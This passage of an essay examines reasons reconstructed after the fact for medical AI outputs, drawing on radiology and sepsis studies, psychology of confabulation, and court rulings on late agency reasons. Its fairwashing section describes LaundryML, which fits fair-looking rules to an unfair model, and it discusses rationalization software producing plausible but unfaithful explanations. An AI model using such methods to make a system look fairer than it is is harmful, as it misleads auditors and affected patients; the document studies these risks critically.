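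For those 83 women, a radiologist could have looked at the marked spot and found a real reason to investigate. This is probably the most favourable evidence for clinicians' reasons in medical imaging, although the system may not have been responding to the visible sign, even when it was in the right place. The reviewers also had the advantage of knowing that every woman had cancer, while a radiologist deciding at the time will see many faint marks that never become cancer.

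In 2025 Hannah Milch and her colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported a more troubling result from a similar study. When a cancer had been invisible on the screening mammogram, the AI flagged the mammogram as suspicious 69 per cent of the time but marked the site of the cancer only 22 per cent of the time. The AI may have been responding to something about the whole breast that raises a woman's risk, or many of the flags may have been false alarms in women who happened to have cancer. Either way, a radiologist who explained the flag by what she saw at the marked spot would usually have been describing healthy tissue.

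Neither study shows that AI reads mammograms better than radiologists, because both included only cancers that radiologists had missed. This selection guaranteed the radiologists a score of zero and left out any cancers that they found but the AI would have missed.

Sovanlal Mukherjee and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic (2022) directly compared models with radiologists at detecting pancreatic cancer before diagnosis. They used CT scans that 155 patients had undergone between three months and three years before their diagnosis, along with scans of 265 people with a normal pancreas. The models outperformed the radiologists, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.98 compared with 0.66. However, more than a third of the people in the study went on to develop the cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary practice.

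These models used 34 numerical measurements of brightness and texture in the pancreas. The researchers knew exactly which measurements went in, but, as with the forty blood values, most have no equivalent in a doctor's vocabulary. A doctor who told the patient that her pancreas "looked slightly irregular" would be guessing at what the measurements meant.

### What a heat map leaves out

Many imaging tools come with heat maps. As in the retinal studies, these show where in the image a network responded, but not what it responded to. Suppose the map highlights the lower left lung of a patient with a high pneumonia score. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that the network may have responded to the haze of an infection, the outline of the heart, or a texture from the scanner. A radiologist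 looking for pneumonia sees the haze and takes it to be the explanation.

Kaufman and Kirsh (2022), in *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, give an idea of how much a clinician has to add to an AI finding to explain it. They observed 13 radiologists and trainees explaining the chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients, as if a colleague had asked for a second opinion. The participants typically pointed to a region, named what was there (such as a "ground-glass opacity", a hazy area), and said what disease it suggested. They also indicated how sure they were, mentioned alternatives and proposed further tests. They changed these explanations for students, who needed more help connecting the image to the diagnosis.

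A heat map shows only the region. To turn this into a reason, the person reading it has to name the finding and connect it to the disease. Kaufman and Kirsh studied how radiologists explain their own readings, so their study cannot show whether these added steps would match what a network did.

Heat maps are more informative when they highlight something clearly irrelevant. The maps that DeGrave and colleagues made often highlighted the side markers, which led to their experiment with swapped markers. A radiologist who saw such a map would know that something was wrong. She gets no such warning when the map highlights the lung, even if the network is responding to a feature of the scanner visible there.

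The highlighted location can also be wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of three common mapping methods on mammograms. The brightest point of the map fell inside the lesion that experts had outlined in only 41, 30 and 35 per cent of cases. Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones, and several methods still produced similar maps. Those maps must have depended largely on edges and textures in the image, since less and less of what the network had learned remained.

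Durak and colleagues warn radiologists against comparing several maps and choosing the one that fits their clinical intuition. Someone who does this will nearly always find a plausible explanation, but will discard maps that might have revealed that the system was relying on a shortcut. Of 179 radiology studies that included explanations of a deep learning system, only one formally measured the quality of those explanations.

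### Radiologists in three departments

Experiments like these show what a system used, but not what clinicians do when it gives them a finding without a reason. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied this in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022) by observing radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer, and estimate children's ages from their hand bones.

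In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first impressions and came with no explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the results into account in their final judgments. They made an effort to work out how a result related to what they had seen themselves, which Lebovitz and her colleagues call "AI interrogation". Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and made little real use of the tools.

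A radiologist who interrogates an AI result is reconstructing a reason for it. Unlike the specialist's letter, this can change the decision, because she can reject the result if she finds only a blood vessel at the marked spot. She learns much less about the tool, because a visible nodule explains why she agrees with the result but only suggests why the tool marked that spot.

A field study like this is good evidence of what professionals do under ordinary time pressure, which laboratory experiments may miss. It cannot show that interrogating the AI's findings made the lung radiologists more accurate. The departments differed in their tools, tasks and time per patient, any of which might explain why only one engaged with AI. The study also did not establish that any of the three tools outperformed the radiologists who used it.

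### Nurses and the sepsis score

*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020), which draws on interviews and observation, describes how nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had to supply the reasons for an AI system's warnings. The deep learning system, Sepsis Watch, used medical records to estimate each emergency patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can kill quickly unless doctors treat it early. Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team monitored the scores on a tablet and telephoned the emergency physician when a patient's risk was high.

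The system did not show why a patient was at risk. A physician with a crowded department was unlikely to be satisfied with "the computer gave her a high score", particularly from a nurse in another part of the hospital who had never seen the patient. So before calling, nurses looked through the patient's record and found something to tell the physician, such as a fever or an abnormal blood result. They also had to choose a good moment and avoid suggesting that the physician had overlooked something. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because the system disrupted the usual relations between nurses and physicians and would not have worked unless somebody repaired them.

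Like the specialist, the nurses reconstructed their reasons after the fact. If the score had been low, nobody would have searched the record for signs that she was safe.

Yet the reasons were useful, since they were meant to bring a physician to the bedside. The physician could then examine the patient, order tests, and use the findings to decide whether to treat her. If the nurse had mentioned the wrong blood result, the physician could discover the mistake within the hour. The patient who was refused the scarce treatment has no such protection, because the reason for refusing her comes at the end of the process and nobody will check it.

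Still, a nurse who mentions a fever directs the physician's attention to infection, and if something else raised the score, it may go unexamined for a while. Elish and Watkins did not compare what nurses said on the telephone with what had raised the scores, or test whether the system predicted sepsis better than physicians. The hospital could check the nurses' reasons fairly easily by removing the values they mention, as in the engineer's test.

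## What giving and receiving such reasons does to people

Nurses who search a patient's record for something to say about her sepsis score are explaining a judgment they did not make. People often find reasons for their own judgments afterward too, and some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to demand more of AI. Patients accept a doctor's account of her own decision even though she may have invented part of it, so by this argument they have no good reason to reject a specialist's account of an AI system's decision.

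### Reasons that people invent for their own choices

Much of the evidence comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who published *Telling More Than We Can Know* in 1977. In one experiment, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

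In another experiment, students read a job application and rated the applicant. The researchers varied details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The students then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. They were mostly wrong, except about their ratings of her intelligence. Their answers closely matched the guesses of other students, who had never seen the application, about how such details affect people. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgments largely with the common-sense theories they would apply to anyone else's. The specialist who explains a score also relies on general medical ideas about what ought to matter.

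Nisbett and Wilson picked influences that people were likely to miss, so their experiments show that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but not how often they are.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in only 13 per cent of 354 swaps, and counting those who later said they had suspected something raised the total to no more than about a quarter. In the other cases, participants explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. One said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness. People gave reasons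 for the swapped faces with as much detail, emotion and certainty as for the faces they had chosen, so someone who read only the reasons could not have told which were connected to a choice.

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) calls the resulting defence of AI the "equal opacity argument". Its supporters include Zerilli, who thinks people can judge a network by its "beliefs". He and his colleagues argued against the claim that human decisions are more transparent because people can inspect them more deeply. If they are right, a plausible explanation after the fact should be enough for a machine, since that is all anyone gets from a person.

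### Whether a stated reason binds anyone

Peters replies that people's stated reasons affect what they do next. Suppose a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with just as little, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. Because people learn to expect such criticism, they tend to act on the reasons they have given. The manager will probably consider experience in her next decision, even if it played no part in the first.

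He finds support for this in later choice-blindness studies. People who saw the same two faces again tended to choose the one they had defended, even though they had originally rejected it. In another study, researchers misled people about their own answers to a political question. Many accepted the false answers as their own, and the change in their attitudes lasted at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for those answers.

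Software that explains a model has no such effect on the model. In Peters's example, a system uses people's ethnicity to predict whether they will reoffend, but the explanation software attributes the predictions to their age, which happens to correlate with ethnicity. The explanation will stay wrong until somebody corrects it, because producing it does not make the system start using age.

Peters compares a single human with a single machine and sets aside combinations of the two, such as the one that produces a reconstructed reason. When the specialist writes "poor kidney function", he may feel bound to take kidney function seriously in his own later judgments. But his letter doesn't bind the system, and he will still approve a patient with equally poor kidney function who scores 0.45. His reason is therefore no better a guide to future decisions than the software's.

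To the patient, the doctor's reason looks like an ordinary human reason. Peters worries that people will trust machine-made explanations too much because they assume that whoever gives a reason will stick to it. That assumption is more natural when a doctor has signed the explanation, but it is just as mistaken if the AI's score decides every case.

Peters's reply is also limited in what it can establish about people. The participants who kept choosing the face they had defended became more predictable, but what they had said about their first choice was still false. Similarly, a patient could not learn from the specialist's later consistency why the hospital refused her. Peters acknowledges that he knows of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

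The double-standard argument weakens the case for demanding perfect self-knowledge from machines, since we don't expect it from doctors. But the same allowance doesn't apply to a specialist explaining an AI's judgment, because he isn't reporting on his own mind.

### What explaining does to the explainer

Writing a reason also changes what the writer believes. In 1980 Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people two case histories of firefighters. Some read that the successful firefighter liked taking risks and the unsuccessful one was cautious, and others read the reverse. Both patterns are easy to explain, since bold people may act quickly in a fire and careful people may avoid getting anyone killed. Some participants wrote an explanation of the pattern they had read about. The researchers then revealed that they had made up the cases. Participants still tended to believe in the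 pattern, and writing an explanation appeared to make the belief more persistent.

In 1977, Ross, Lepper and two colleagues reported an experiment that is closer to the specialist's task. Participants read a real patient's case history and explained an event that had supposedly happened to the patient later, such as a suicide. The researchers then told them that nobody knew whether the event had occurred. Participants still considered the event more likely than did people who had not explained it. The effect also appeared when participants knew from the start that the event was hypothetical.

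Suppose the hospital discovers that a software fault lowered every score for a week, including the patient's 0.31. A colleague who had seen only the number could disregard it. But the specialist has since used her poor kidney function to argue that she would gain little from the treatment, and her kidney function is still poor. He may go on believing his conclusion, although he had no such opinion before he saw the faulty score.

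Hindsight adds to the problem. In 1981 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave a case history to 75 doctors in five groups. One group estimated the probability of each of four diagnoses. They told each of the other groups that a different one of the four was correct, and asked what probabilities the doctors would have given without knowing this. Doctors who heard that one of the less likely diagnoses was correct gave it a far higher probability than the first group had. A specialist who sees a low score may likewise feel that he would have predicted it. This feeling is poor evidence that he understands the system.

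The effects could accumulate. Suppose a specialist blames the kidneys in 200 refusal letters, but the system relies on heart tracings. Each letter seems to him like more evidence that kidney patients do badly, and he starts to underestimate their chances when he reads records without a score. The hospital would then lose some of the value of his independent opinion, because that opinion would reflect a distorted version of the system's judgments. This is speculation, and nobody in these experiments was explaining an AI system's output. An accurate system also gives people better grounds for keeping a belief than the invented cases of two firefighters do.

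Psychologists have found a partial remedy. Anderson reported in 1982 that people gave up discredited beliefs more readily if they had also explained how the opposite could be true. In 1988 Arkes and colleagues reduced hindsight bias among neuropsychologists by asking them for a reason supporting each possible diagnosis. Before explaining a score of 0.31, the specialist could write two sentences on why the patient might have scored 0.62. If that was just as easy, he would learn that his explanation had little to do with the number.

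### What wrong advice does to clinicians

Colleagues and other doctors are often the first to read a reason for an AI output, and they can act on it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help them notice when the AI is wrong.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure from case descriptions and X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were correct about 73 per cent of the time on their own. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw a heat map as an explanation. According to The Hospitalist, 231 clinicians were in the group without explanations and 226 were in the group with them.

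The researchers also showed the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not restore it, even when they highlighted thin bones instead of the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues had discovered a shortcut from similar maps, but they were looking for faults in a model, while Jabbour's clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. Many of the clinicians apparently did not ask why bones would affect the model's prediction.

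Wrong advice can mislead experts even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

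One cause may be that people look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study published in July 2026 that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the radiologists spent less time looking at the images, and their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Someone who stops looking for evidence against an AI's output will also find the output easier to explain.

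Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tried to measure how much heat maps help. Their study appeared in *European Radiology* in 2026, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the design. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heat maps. The researchers secretly moved 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations one step up or down the standard scale of suspicion.

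Without heat maps, the radiologists followed the AI's altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 per cent) when they saw it before forming an opinion. When they saw it after their own first reading, they abandoned a correct opinion for the altered one in 61 of 180 (33.9 per cent). Heat maps lowered these figures to 32 and 31 (17.8 and 17.2 per cent). The least experienced readers benefited most, but even the most experienced erred in about one in six altered cases.

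The second figure matters for the suggestion that a specialist should write down his own opinion before seeing the score. Forming an opinion first did little to stop these radiologists from changing it, so the hospital would have to keep the original note and not let him revise it.

It is less clear why heat maps helped here and not in Jabbour's experiment. Readers always saw them in the last round, after they had already read the mammograms twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The maps may also have helped because the researchers changed the recommendation after the model had produced it. The map probably still reflected the original recommendation, and a radiologist might notice the mismatch. A specialist explaining the altered recommendation would have looked for evidence that fit it, so the radiologist would have lost that clue. The study had only six readers at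 one hospital, half of the examinations showed cancer, and the error rate was unusually high, so it cannot show how often any of this happens in practice.

Clinicians can also write down one assessment and act on another. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee doctors who assessed breast images alongside risk estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate. If one of these patients had asked for the reason, the correct category in her record would not have explained the doctor's decision.

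### Explanations written in a radiologist's language

Two experiments come closer to testing reconstructed reasons, because people or software composed the explanations to fit advice that already existed.

In 2022 Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues gave eight chest X-ray cases to 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists. For each case, the doctors received advice from "ChestAId", which the researchers presented as an AI system about as accurate as an expert. The system did not exist. A panel of radiologists had prepared the advice, and three radiologists made the accompanying explanations. Half were boxes drawn around the supposedly important part of the image. The others compared the X-ray with a typical example of the disease. Each doctor received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

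With correct advice, doctors were right 92.8 per cent of the time if they saw boxes and 85.3 per cent if they saw comparisons. With wrong advice, they were right only 23.6 and 26.1 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On an X-ray of a dislocated joint at the collarbone, all 75 doctors who saw a box with the correct diagnosis were right, compared with 3 of the 23 who saw a box with a wrong one.

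Boxes also made doctors agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, although doctors did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful. The experiment had no group that saw advice without explanations, so it cannot show how much harm the explanations did. It does show that experts can explain a wrong diagnosis in a way that most other doctors accept, or at least do not recognize as wrong.

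In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used software that had learned from real radiology reports to link findings to visible evidence. The software first predicted a finding, such as pneumonia, and then wrote a sentence to support it. The specialist does much the same after reading a score, except that the software could draw on the model's own representation of the image. The 85 doctors and medical students in the study each judged 80 X-rays. They saw the AI's finding alone or with a heat map, a written explanation, or both.

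The participants liked written explanations best. They thought the system with heat maps was on average 17 per cent less accurate than the one with sentences, although both were equally accurate by design. But when the AI was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. The most misleading cases combined a wrong finding with a largely correct explanation. For example, an explanation might accurately describe a hazy area in the lower lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. In such cases, people given written explanations were about 10 per cent more likely to accept the AI's mistake than people who saw no explanation. This is a problem for the view that a good reason is enough, because a specialist's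 true statement about a patient's kidneys may make a mistaken score more convincing. People did best when they had both a written explanation and a heat map, and the quality of the explanations matched that of the advice.

### When written reasoning helps

The most favourable result for written reasons comes from a 2026 trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received answers from the language model GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

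Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little explanation. Those who saw the list of five did not do significantly better than those working alone. Part of the advantage came from better advice, because the model was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it did not. The reasoning still helped after a statistical adjustment for this, but it had no significant effect in cases where the three versions of the model were all correct or all wrong. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this last comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

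They think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the model. How often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly bears this out:

| What radiologists saw | Correct diagnosis, correct explanation | Correct diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
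| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses much less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but just as often as with hardly any explanation. When the diagnosis was correct, faulty reasoning did not deter them from accepting it. They seem to have judged the diagnosis for themselves, without much regard for the quality of the argument. That may be sensible for a radiologist who has the scan in front of her, but it means that her agreement is weak evidence that the argument was sound.

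GPT-4 also outperformed every group of radiologists in this trial. When a system is better than its users, an explanation can improve their accuracy merely by persuading them to defer to it. Suppose again that the system is right about 90 patients in 100 and the specialist about 80. If he defers to it in half of their 26 disagreements, he will be right about 85 patients in 100. If persuasive explanations lead him to defer in 80 per cent of them, he will be right about 88, even if every explanation names the wrong organ. He will also repeat more of the system's mistakes that he would have avoided by himself, about six in 100 patients instead of four. Improved accuracy is therefore a good reason to give doctors an explanation, but weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

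Explanations sometimes help little more than AI predictions alone. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding a map of what had influenced the AI raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

### What recipients find satisfying

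A patient usually cannot check a scan, so she has to judge a reason by how it sounds. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built software to give reasons that sound human and need not reflect how a system works. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They turned the recordings into example sentences and trained a neural network to produce similar ones for a computer player's moves.

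They then showed 53 adults videos of three robots fetching food in a dangerous landscape. The robots behaved identically, but one gave human-style reasons, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. The participants were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons. One participant wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another said that its explanations let people get into its mind. But its explanations came from what human players had said about their own thinking, so they were a poor guide to how the robot chose its moves.

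Ehsan and colleagues expected such reasons to increase trust, but they measured only satisfaction. They also compared the reasons with very weak alternatives. The study shows that people would rather hear "I had to wait for a gap" than "I will move right", but it doesn't show that they prefer an invented reason to an equally readable true one. The researchers left it to later work to find out how inaccurate a reason can be before people lose confidence in it.

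In some settings, a reason with almost no content can persuade people. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues reported an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people waiting at a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed to a bare request, 94 per cent agreed if the person said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed if she said only that she had to make copies. With 20 pages, 24 per cent agreed with or without the reason about making copies, and 42 per cent agreed if she said she was in a rush. People apparently paid more attention when agreeing meant a longer wait.

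In a small 2019 laboratory study, Malin Eiband and colleagues ran a similar test with software that recommended food. Explanations that conveyed no information produced about as much trust as real ones. A refusal of treatment is more like the 20 pages than the five, so patients may read the specialist's letter critically. But unlike an empty explanation, "poor kidney function" is specific and medically sensible, so careful reading would not expose it. The patient would need access to the system to discover that it was irrelevant.

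### An acceptable rule fitted to an unfair model

An organization that knows its system is unfair could take advantage of this. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use the word in their title for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. To show how easily it can be done, they wrote a program called LaundryML. It asks an opaque model for its decisions about a group of people, and then searches for short lists of "if-then" rules that give nearly the same decisions but treat two groups more equally. The program tries to make this total as small as possible:

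(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Length is the number of rules, and λ sets the penalty for each one. A dishonest company can raise β to make the search give more weight to appearing fair and less to matching the model.

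A set of rules can look much fairer than a model while agreeing with it nearly all the time. Suppose a hospital's system refuses 200 of 500 patients from one district and 300 of 500 from another, a gap of 20 percentage points. The hospital publishes a rule to describe the system, but the rule would refuse 30 more patients from the first district and 30 fewer from the second. It would agree with the system on about 940 of the 1,000 patients, yet its gap would be only 8 points. The hospital could truthfully say that the rule describes its system with 94 per cent accuracy.

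In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested how far simple explanatory models could make unfair models look fair. They found explanatory models that were less than half as unfair as the models they explained, yet agreed with them for more than 92 per cent of people in data on income, 96 per cent in data on bank marketing, 90 per cent in data on credit and 81 per cent in data on reoffending. The explanations worked about as well for people not used to build them, and for other opaque models trained on the same task. An auditor therefore could not reliably catch the deception by checking agreement on new cases. The researchers suggest looking instead at the whole range of explanations that closely match a model. If some are fair and others very unfair, the organization had room to choose a flattering one.

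In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed people with legal training different explanations of a bail system that used race and gender. Far more participants were willing to trust the system when the explanation left out race and gender and instead cited acceptable features correlated with them.

The specialist is not trying to deceive anyone, but because he cites only medical reasons, his letters can, one at a time, make an unfair system look fair. He does not have to search for flattering rules. For explanations of a single decision, Aïvodji and colleagues count an explanation as matching the model if it leads to the same answer for that person, and "Poor kidneys, so refuse" does so for the refused patient. An administrator who wanted the system to look fair would only have to ask him to keep writing sensible letters.

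No trial seems to have tested experts' reconstructed reasons on the people that real decisions were about. The clinicians in these experiments were deciding about someone else, and Ehsan's participants were watching imaginary robots. Nobody has compared refused patients who were given an expert's reconstructed reason with others who were told that the reason was unknown, to see what they believed, whether they appealed, and which of their results they asked the hospital to check.

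The last of these would be fairly easy to measure. Suppose 5 per cent of patients whose letter gave their kidneys as the reason asked for a new heart tracing, compared with 15 per cent of those whose letter gave no reason and invited them to question any result. A trial with about 140 patients in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. A hospital could not ethically invent reasons for the trial, but one that already sends such letters could randomly replace half of them with the more candid version.

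## Whether the law accepts reasons supplied afterwards

Courts dealt with officials who decided first and explained later long before AI systems existed. If the refused patient sued, a court might ask whether the hospital relied on her poor kidney function when it refused her or only thought of it afterward. Most of the rules on reasons supplied afterward bind public authorities, so this section assumes that the hospital is public and that a court can review its refusals.

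### An agency must defend the reasons it gave

In 1937, the managers of an American utility company began sending plans for its reorganization to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had to approve them. While the Commission considered the plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares, about 8 per cent of the total, for about $328,000. Under the final plan, these shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission found no dishonesty, but it refused to let the managers exchange their shares on the same terms as other shareholders because it believed courts had long forbidden managers to trade in such circumstances.

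In the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943), the majority found that courts had never forbidden managers to buy their company's stock merely because they were managers. The Commission then defended its order on another ground, saying it had learned from long experience how much power managers have over the timing of a reorganization. The majority accepted that the Commission could act on such experience, but would not uphold the order on a ground the Commission had not relied on when it made the order.

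An American appeals court upholds a lower court's ruling if the result is correct, even if the lower court gave the wrong reason for it. Courts also uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, as Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*. So a good reason is enough, whoever finds it, when American courts review judges and legislators, but not when they review agencies. The majority in Chenery explained the difference by pointing out that Congress had asked the Commission, not the courts, to judge which reorganizations were fair, so a court that supplied the missing judgment would be doing the Commission's job.

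Three justices dissented. Hugo Black thought the majority was only making the Commission "use more words". His view gained support when the Commission refused the managers again and the Supreme Court let the refusal stand in 1947.

A court that followed Chenery would ignore reasons first given after the hospital's decision. The specialist found the reason "poor kidney function" after seeing the score but before the hospital told the patient anything, and he put it in the refusal letter, so it counts as the reason the hospital gave when it acted. If the hospital had refused her without giving a reason, and its lawyers had first mentioned her kidneys in court, the court would ignore that reason, however relevant it was.

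### New reasons from a new official

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court applied *Chenery* to the head of a department. The case was about DACA, a policy that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In September 2017, Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended the policy on the ground that it was unlawful. A district court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a better one. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and wrote a memorandum defending it. She repeated that DACA was unlawful, and added that its legality was at least doubtful and that there were policy reasons for ending it, such as showing that the government would enforce immigration law against everyone.

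According to the Supreme Court, Nielsen could either explain Duke's original reason more fully or make a new decision for new reasons. She chose to explain the old decision, so the majority ignored everything she had added to Duke's reason. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule exists to stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court, whereas Nielsen ran the department. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". The Court then rejected Duke's explanation, partly because she had not considered continuing to protect people from deportation while withdrawing the benefits that came with the policy.

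The majority thought the rule was worth keeping because the public can respond properly to an agency's reasons only if it hears them when the agency acts. It added that late reasons may just be convenient positions for a lawsuit, and that changing the reasons forces the agency's opponents to "chase a moving target".

The refused patient faced this last problem when she disproved the claim about her kidneys and the specialist cited her lungs instead. Under the rule in Regents, the hospital could explain its claim about her kidneys to the court in more detail, but it could not defend the original refusal by citing her lungs. It could still reopen her case and refuse her again because of her lungs. She could then challenge the new decision, but the reason given for it would be another reconstruction.

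*Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (Eidelson 2021) argues that the majority mainly wanted to make the administration answer to the public. (Eidelson had represented some of the people who challenged the end of DACA.) In 2017 the administration had insisted that the law left it no choice, which was easier to defend than choosing to end a popular policy. Nielsen's memorandum presented the decision as a choice, but hardly anyone noticed. Eidelson found no mention of the memorandum in a database of nearly 3,000 American newspapers in the week after she issued it. If the Court had accepted her reasons, the administration could have ended DACA by choice without defending that choice in public.

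Kavanaugh predicted that the department would reissue the memorandum as a new decision. It did not, and DACA remained in place. Requiring a new decision therefore made a great difference in Regents, although it had been a formality in Chenery.

Eidelson accepts that the vast majority of agency decisions attract too little public interest for his argument to matter, and the refusal of one patient is surely among them. But the public has an interest in knowing that a score decides who gets a scarce treatment. If thousands of patients receive letters about kidneys and lungs, people may argue about the specialists' medical judgment instead of the use of the score.

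### Contrived reasons

An agency can also give a false reason at the time it makes a decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Supreme Court (2019) considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. The government had to hand over more than 12,000 pages of internal material, which showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Officials tried and failed to get two other offices to request the data. Ross eventually contacted the attorney general himself, and his own staff contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the data.

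A majority of the justices agreed that enforcing the Voting Rights Act would have been an adequate reason. A different majority concluded that this reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the department. It held that agencies must offer genuine justifications that courts and the public can examine. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, saying that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared endless disputes about officials' motives.

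The specialist resembles Ross's policy director, since both knew the outcome before they looked for a reason. But judges would probably accept the specialist's letter. The Court said that judges may normally look into officials' thinking only with strong evidence of bad faith, and that they may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. The specialist honestly believes that poor kidney function counts against treatment, and he has no hidden purpose.

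The specialist's letter would be harder to defend under Eidelson's reading of the case. The dissenters took the majority to forbid only reasons that played no part in a decision. Eidelson thinks that standard is too lenient, because an agency that says it acted for a reason implies that the reason was sufficient. If the agency would have acted differently without an undisclosed reason, it has misled the public. The letter fails this test, as it failed Schwartzman's test of sincerity, because the specialist would not have refused the patient for her kidneys alone.

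The patient would also have trouble proving her case. Ross's officials left many documents, but no document records why the system produced 0.31. The best substitute would be to rerun the system with a different kidney result, which would require the hospital's cooperation or a court order.

### England: late reasons that may be true

In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, a 1995 Court of Appeal case, a man who had moved from Greece had applied to a London council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, received no reply and turned him down. Once the case was in court, an officer stated in an affidavit that the decision letter had not given the true reasons. He suggested that the real problem was that the man had accommodation available in Greece.

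The Housing Act 1985 required the council to give written reasons for finding that someone had made himself homeless intentionally. According to a report of the same judgment, the Court of Appeal refused to let the council defend its decision with wholly different reasons, and held that the applicant was entitled to have it quashed. Lord Justice Hutchison said an authority may sometimes use later evidence to clarify its reasons or to correct a slip, such as a missing word. But he thought such evidence should normally offer "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction".

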